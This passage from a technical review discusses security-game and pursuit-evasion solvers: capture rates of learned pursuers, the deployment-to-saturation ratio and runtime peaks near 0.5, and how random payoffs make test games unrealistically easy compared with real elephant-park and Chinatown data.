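| Map | Places | R2PS against the table's evader | PSRO against the table's evader | R2PS against an evader trained to beat it |
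|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 100 | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Downtown | 206 | 99% | 3% | 92% |
| Times Square | 171 | 95% | 4% | 27% |
| Sydney Opera House | 183 | 95% | 11% | 31% |
| Hollywood Walk of Fame | 201 | 38% | 0% | 10% |
| Sagrada Família | 231 | 20% | 0% | 20% |

On average across all ten maps, the new pursuers caught the table's evader 73% of the time, while PSRO's pursuers caught it 19% of the time. The new pursuers' average fell to 50% against evaders trained specifically to escape them.

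The fall from 95% to 27% at Times Square shows that the table's evader is not the most dangerous opponent. Its strategy is optimal against pursuers who see everything, but is not designed to exploit the blind spots of pursuers who don't. A perfect evader would do at least as well as the trained one, so the last column is an optimistic estimate of the worst case, even though the paper's title calls the strategies "worst-case robust".

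Lu and colleagues also tested how much assuming a random evader lowers the pursuers' success rate. When the pursuers used the trained evader's actual strategy to update their belief, success rose from 31% to 54% at the Sydney Opera House and from 27% to 42% at Times Square. A real pursuer wouldn't know that strategy, but an equilibrium solver such as HSVI calculates the evader's strategy and the belief together.

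On seven larger maps, with 744 to 2,065 places, the pursuers caught the table's evader between 33% and 76% of the time. Choosing a move took less than 0.01 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 6 to 139 seconds for recomputing the table. These maps have 35 to 98 times as many places as the 21-cell grid that took HSVI almost three hours. But HSVI proved that neither side could gain more than 1 point out of 100 on that grid. For the larger maps, nobody knows how far the pursuers are from the best possible strategy, or how often two pursuers with such limited sight could succeed.

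## Which instances are hard and how test instances are chosen

Researchers usually compare solvers on games they generate themselves, because security agencies don't publish their payoffs. They therefore have to choose how many guards the defender gets, and a solver that looks fast with two guards may be slow with eight.

### The deployment-to-saturation ratio

In *The Deployment-to-Saturation Ratio in Security Games* (2012), Jain and colleagues looked for a single number that identifies the hardest games of every kind. Neither the number of guards nor the ratio of guards to targets works. The hardest games had 8 guards for 15 targets (53%) when each guard protected one target, 20 air marshals for 100 flights (20%) when each tour covered two flights, and 10 marshals for 100 flights (10%) when each tour covered four.

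Their alternative is the *deployment-to-saturation ratio*. Deployment is the amount of resources the defender has, and saturation is the smallest amount beyond which more would bring no benefit. What counts as a resource depends on the game:

| Game | Deployment | Saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Each guard protects one target | Number of guards | Guards needed to cover every target for certain |
| Each marshal flies a tour | Number of marshals | Marshals needed to cover every flight for certain |
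| Patrols make tours of limited length | Longest tour allowed | Shortest limit that lets the team visit every target |

The third row is the least obvious, because the number of patrols stays fixed and only the length of their tours changes. Jain, Leyton-Brown and Tambe give an example in *A Study of Phase Transitions in Security Games*, a symposium version of the same work. One patrol's base lies midway between two targets, 5 units from each. A trip to one target and back takes 10 units and a trip to both takes 20, so a tour limit of 10 gives a ratio of 10/20, or 0.5.

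Each target in the example has its own attacker, who gains 100 from a successful attack and loses 70 if caught. An attacker stays away once the chance of meeting the patrol reaches 100/170, or 0.588. The patrol can deter one attacker and visit the other target with the remaining probability of 0.412. The defender gains 20 from a catch and loses 100 from a successful attack, so its expected loss is 50.6. Raising the limit to 15 would raise the ratio to 0.75 but leave the game unchanged, because no tour shorter than 20 units reaches both targets.

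### Where the runtimes peak

Jain and colleagues generated 100 random games for each setting and averaged the runtimes. For the games with guards and marshals, they drew rewards uniformly between 1 and 10 and penalties between −10 and −1. They tested eight algorithms, including DOBSS, ERASER and ASPEN. These are some of the times at the hardest point:

| Game | Solver | Ratio | Mean runtime (seconds) |
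|---|---|---|---|
| 15 targets, 2 attacker types | One linear programme per combination of attacks | 0.53 | 27.9 |
| 15 targets, 2 attacker types | BRASS | 0.53 | 17 |
| 10 targets, 3 attacker types | DOBSS | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| 75 targets, 2 attacker types | ERASER | 0.49 | 1.8 |
| 100 flights, tours of two | ASPEN | 0.50 | 6.4 |
| 100 flights, tours of four | ASPEN | 0.50 | 28.9 |
| 8 targets, one patrol, an attacker for each target | Branch and price | 0.50 | 108.2 |
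| 8 targets, two patrols, an attacker for each target | Branch and price | 0.50 | 144.0 |
| 8 targets, one patrol, a single attacker | Branch and price | 0.50 | 2.0 |

BRASS computes a slightly different equilibrium, in which the attacker may settle for a target that is nearly the best. The patrol-tour solvers were new and work much like ASPEN, adding tours only as they need them. (The paper also gives 1.9 milliseconds for ASPEN on 50 flights. That would make 100 flights more than 3,000 times slower, so the unit is probably a misprint for seconds.)

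The peak did not depend on the underlying solver either. With 50 targets, ERASER's runtime was highest at 25 guards for each of four methods in the commercial package CPLEX and for the free solver GLPK. At 25 guards, GLPK took 1.6 seconds and one of the CPLEX methods took 0.9 seconds.

The hardest ratio was between 0.48 and 0.54 in all the experiments. Some games can't have a ratio of exactly 0.5 because guards and targets come in whole numbers, so Jain and colleagues concluded that the true peak is at 0.5.

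### Why the middle is hard

DOBSS and the method with one linear programme per combination of attacks both have a variable for every placement of the guards, which explains the peak in their runtimes. With 15 targets, there are 455 placements for three guards, 6,435 for eight and 105 for thirteen. The number of placements is always largest when the guards can cover half the targets, so these solvers would slow down there even if the strategic problem were no harder.

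ERASER is better evidence because it has one coverage probability per target, so its programme is the same size for 5 guards as for 37, yet it was still slowest near the middle. A likely reason is that many combinations of attacked targets remain plausible there. With few guards, the defender can't persuade an attacker to give up their favourite targets, so the solver can quickly rule out the rest. With many guards, the defender can get close to the best conceivable payoff, so the solver's upper bound soon meets its best solution.

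The ratio also doesn't measure worst-case difficulty, which depends on the sets of targets the guards can cover together. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016) proves that solving zero-sum security games is in general as hard as finding the defender's best response, with exceptions. Suppose a road connects every pair of junctions, and each guard stands at a junction and protects every road that meets there. Finding the placement that protects the greatest total value of roads is NP-hard. But if all roads are worth the same, choosing the junctions uniformly at random is optimal by symmetry, whatever the number of guards.

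### How firm is the figure of 0.5?

The exact location of the peak depends on how one measures saturation. Saturation is defined as the point where more guards bring no benefit, but Jain and colleagues count the guards needed to cover every target with certainty. The two numbers can differ considerably.

Suppose the mildest penalty an attacker can suffer at any target is −1. The attacker can always choose that target, so no defence can push the attacker's expected payoff below −1. At another target with a reward of 5 and a penalty of −5, a guard who is there 60% of the time already reduces the attacker's payoff to 5 − 10 × 0.6 = −1, so guarding it more brings no benefit. For 50 targets and two attacker types, with payoffs drawn from the ranges above, about 37 guards on average protect the defender as well as 50 would. The peak at 25 guards is at a ratio of about 0.7 to those 37.

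The saturation figures for marshals have a different problem, which is that they are too low for full coverage. For 100 flights and tours of two, Jain and colleagues give 40 marshals, who can cover at most 80 flights. Covering all 100 with certainty takes at least 50 marshals, which would put the peak at 0.4 or lower. The same is true for tours of four, where they give 20 marshals and full coverage takes at least 25. Their games did not allow two marshals to cover the same flight, so an extra marshal may have had no free tour left, which could explain the lower numbers.

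The easy-hard-easy pattern is well supported, since it appeared in three kinds of game and with solvers that work in different ways. The exact value of 0.5 is less certain, so it is better to generate test games with several numbers of guards than to rely on one ratio.

### The phase transition

Jain and colleagues draw a second argument for 0.5 from research on logical formulas. In the 3-SAT problem, the task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy every clause in a list, where each clause has three conditions. Random formulas with few clauses per variable almost always have a solution, and those with many almost never do. The change is abrupt, at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and formulas near that point are also the hardest to decide. Researchers call such a change a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing.

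A formula either has a solution or doesn't, but every security game has a best commitment. To get a yes-or-no question, Jain and colleagues ask whether the defender can secure a payoff of at least D. The answer depends on D, so they need a rule for choosing it:

1. Generate 100 random games at a ratio of 0.5 and solve them.
2. Set D to the median of the defender's best payoffs.
3. Generate games at other ratios and record the share in which the defender can secure D.

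The share rose from near 0 to near 1 as the ratio increased, and was between 0.47 and 0.54 at the hardest points reported. When each guard protected one target, the rise became steeper as the number of targets grew from 50 to 100 to 150. This is how a true phase transition should behave, with the rise approaching a sudden jump as the games get larger.

But the share must be about half at a ratio of 0.5, because D is the median there. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only the steepness is a real finding. If they had used the median at 0.3, the share would have crossed one half at 0.3. The steepness would probably still look similar, because the best payoff rises with the number of guards and varies less between random games when there are more targets. In 3-SAT, the location of the change doesn't depend on a choice like this. The phase transition is therefore weak evidence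 that the hardest games are at 0.5, and the measured runtimes are much stronger evidence.

### The games that earlier studies used

Before 2012, researchers mostly tested solvers on the easy side. Jain and colleagues calculated the ratios in several earlier comparisons. One compared HBGS, another exact solver for several attacker types, with DOBSS at ratios between 0.1 and 0.2. The tests of BRASS used 3 guards for 10 targets, a ratio of 0.3. The tests of RUGGED, the solver for checkpoints on road networks, used ratios of 0.1 and, mostly, 0.2. Three other studies didn't describe their games in enough detail to calculate a ratio.

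An easy test set may still rank solvers correctly, but it can hide how quickly their runtimes grow. Jain and colleagues released a program that generates all three kinds of game at a ratio of 0.5.

Some later work still used few guards. *Designing the Game to Play* (2018) studies a defender who can also change the payoffs of a limited number of targets. In its runtime tests, the defender has either one guard or one for every ten targets. Most runs of the mixed-integer programme hit the five-minute limit at 100 targets or more, while a specialised algorithm was barely slower with one guard per ten targets than with a single guard. This is a different problem, so its hardest ratio of guards to targets needn't be 0.5, but we can't locate that ratio from tests that only cover 0.1 and below.

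SNARES, the successor to RUGGED, was tested on a more realistic case, the road network of Mumbai. With four possible targets, it took 18 seconds to place one checkpoint, 1,209 seconds to place five, 27 to place ten and 13 to place fifteen. Jain and colleagues say the 2012 results predict this rise and fall. They didn't calculate the ratio, but we can estimate it. Closing every street around the attackers' three starting points would stop all attacks, and intersections in this network have about four streets on average, so saturation is probably no more than about a dozen checkpoints. That would put five checkpoints somewhere in the middle. Since they tested only four numbers of checkpoints, the true peak could be anywhere between two and nine.

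### Where optimising pays most

Jain and colleagues also argue that the hard games are the ones that matter most to security agencies, because a defender with almost no guards can't achieve much and one with plenty doesn't need a clever schedule. To test this, they compared ERASER's optimal strategy with a simple rule that ranks targets by how much an attacker would gain from attacking them, then spreads the guards evenly over the top targets, covering twice as many targets as there are guards. With 50 targets and payoffs ranging from −10 to 10, ERASER's strategy was better by 5.07 at a ratio of 0.5 and by 0.21 at a ratio of 1.

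The simple rule is a weak baseline for the solver at a guard-to-target ratio of 0.5. With 25 guards and 50 targets, twice the number of guards equals the number of targets, so the ranking has no effect and the rule guards every target half the time. A rule that still favoured valuable targets would probably lose by less. At a ratio of 1, the simple rule guards every target with certainty, but the optimal strategy still does slightly better, because leaving a target less than fully guarded can draw the attacker to a place where the defender does well.

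The argument shows the ratio at which a solver could help the most, but not the ratios at which real agencies operate, since agencies don't choose their budgets to make the ratio 0.5.

### Why random payoffs can make games too easy

Choosing the right number of guards doesn't make a random game realistic. In GUARD, a framework for building test games from public data, Krever and colleagues prove two theorems about games in which each side's payoffs are independent random numbers.

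The first concerns payoff tables with n actions per side and random entries between 0 and 1, where the best single action already earns the defender nearly 1. This happens because the attacker's reply to each action gives the defender just a random payoff, and the defender can choose the action with the highest of these n payoffs.

Mixing actions brings the defender's payoff even closer to 1. In the proof, the defender picks the cell that the attacker likes best among those where the defender gets almost 1. The defender plays that cell's row nearly all the time, and occasionally plays other rows that make the attacker prefer that cell's column. Mixing about log n actions is enough to make the shortfall from 1 proportional to √(log n)/n^1.5, and no strategy can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Finding such a strategy takes a solver much less work than the size of the table suggests.

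The second theorem is about security games. Both sides get 0 if the attacked target has a guard. Otherwise the attacker gains a random amount between 0 and 1 and the defender loses an independent random amount in the same range. In this example there is one guard and five targets:

| Target | Attacker's gain | Defender's loss | Coverage needed to make D the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
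| B | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |

The defender needs only a third of the guard's time to make D as attractive to the attacker as any other target, and then loses 0.05. If the defender instead lost whatever the attacker gained, the best strategy with the same guard would lose 0.65. The defender does so well in the random game only because it happens to lose almost nothing when a target that attackers like is attacked.

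The more targets there are, the easier it is to find one like D. The top values among T random numbers are about 1/T apart, so one guard can make any of roughly the top √(2T) targets the attacker's favourite. With 50 targets that is ten, and the smallest of ten random losses is about 0.09 on average. In general, Krever and colleagues prove that a single guard can keep the expected loss to the order of 1/√T when each schedule covers one target. (As printed, the theorem requires more guards than schedules, but the proof and the discussion after it are about games with fewer.)

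Real attackers and defenders tend to value the same targets, such as power stations. Jain and colleagues generated their games for guards and marshals with random payoffs, which could make them unrealistic. Their games with an attacker for each target avoid this problem because the defender loses exactly what a successful attacker gains. The runtime still peaked at 0.5 in those games, but they had at most eight targets.

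### Elephants and Chinatown

Krever and colleagues then compared games built from real data with randomised copies of them. The wildlife game uses 3,183 recorded positions of six elephants in Lobéké National Park, Cameroon. It divides the park into a grid of 49 cells and groups the positions into ten targets, which rangers protect from three bases. The infrastructure game has five police stations and 23 targets in Manhattan's Chinatown, such as clinics and power equipment. Each target's value depends on its type and how many people live nearby.

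For the Stackelberg games, they listed every combination of schedules in a payoff table and solved one linear programme per attacked target, using the commercial solver Gurobi on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory. When each patrol protected a single target, every game took 0.04 seconds or less. When patrols could cover several targets, the results were:

| Version | Elephants: seconds | Elephants: defender's payoff | Elephants: options mixed | Chinatown: seconds | Chinatown: defender's payoff | Chinatown: options mixed |
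|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.46 | −0.207 | 9 | 838 | −0.408 | 14 |
| Random payoff table | 0.52 | −0.035 | 2 | 541.5 | −0.026 | 1.7 |
| Random target values | 0.35 | −0.253 | 1.7 | 116.2 | −0.013 | 1 |
| Random target values and schedules | 0.45 | −0.270 | 1.4 | 1.57 | −0.032 | 1 |

In the random Chinatown games, the defender could escape with almost no loss by playing one or two options, as the theorems predict. These games were also faster to solve, and more than 500 times faster when the schedules were random too. The pattern is less clear in the elephant games, where runtimes hardly differed and the defender did worse with random target values than with real ones.

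In zero-sum games the effect was reversed. The equilibria of the real games mixed only about 40% to 70% as many actions as those of the random games, and iterative methods such as strategy generation converged faster on the real games. In their presentation of the work, Krever and colleagues say that random games take longer to solve. The paper qualifies this for one test, in which a mixed-integer programme limits how many actions the defender may mix. Real games took longer when the limit was high, while runtimes for random games peaked at low limits and then fell. So we can't correct for random payoffs by assuming that they always make games easier, or always harder.

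None of this tests the peak at 0.5. The Stackelberg comparisons used two patrols for ten elephant targets and three for 23 Chinatown targets. If each patrol covers one target, the ratios are 0.2 and 0.13. If patrols cover several, nobody has worked out the saturation number. More importantly, the real and random versions had the same number of patrols, so each comparison shows the effect of the payoffs and schedules at one ratio.

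Other settings also strongly affected runtime in further runs on the Chinatown game. With three patrols, solving the game took 225 seconds for patrols of six steps, 839 for seven and 2,857 for eight. Requiring a patrol to spend two steps at a target instead of one reduced the seven-step time from 839 seconds to 114. Longer patrols reach more targets, which raises the ratio, but they also add schedules to the payoff table, so these runs can't separate the two effects. A proper test would fix the map, the patrol length and the target values, and add patrols one at a time until another brings no benefit.

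### Would hidden attackers change the picture?

There seems to be no published test of a deployment-to-saturation ratio for games in which the defender can't see the attacker's earlier moves, though one may exist under another name. The patrol-tour games of 2012 don't count because they have no hidden earlier moves.

The main obstacle is defining saturation. In a discounted pursuit game, an extra pursuer nearly always shortens the chase, so adding pursuers keeps helping until there are enough to catch the evader on the first move. It might be better to define saturation as the number needed to guarantee an eventual capture, but that number can be hard to find. For example, three pursuers side by side fill a column of the 3 × N grid, yet an evader could still get past by swapping places with one of them.

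On patrolled maps, one could keep a single guard and vary how long an attack takes, much as Jain and colleagues varied the tour length. Saturation would then occur when an attack takes as long as the shortest route that visits every place and returns to the start, since a guard on that route would interrupt it. On a map of 17 places, the route takes at least 17 steps, so the three-step and four-step attacks in the experiments with HSVI last at most 0.18 and 0.24 of the saturation length. Runtime rose sharply between them, as we would expect either on the way up to a peak or if longer attacks made every game harder. Testing attacks of 8 or 12 steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

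How a solver represents the guards could also create or hide a peak in runtime. In the intrusion games, each guard in a zone of five places has five possible positions, so one to five guards have 5, 25, 125, 625 and 3,125 combinations. If the solver treated the guards as interchangeable and put at most one in each place, there would be 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. The first count keeps growing long after the defender's problem has become easy, while the second is largest in the middle, like the number of placements in a one-shot game. To show that the hard region comes from the game rather than the solver, a test would need at least two solvers that store strategies differently, as ERASER and DOBSS do.

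The accuracy target also matters, because more guards reduce the possible losses. A gap of 1 is then looser relative to those losses, and games with many guards may look easy only for that reason. Researchers would have to scale the gap, for example to the difference between the optimal strategy and a simple patrol. They would also have to count unfinished runs, which would be most common at the peak. With 100 games at each of nine ratios and a limit of ten hours per game, the test could take up to 9,000 hours for one solver, which is about a year on a single processor core or a little over a week on fifty.
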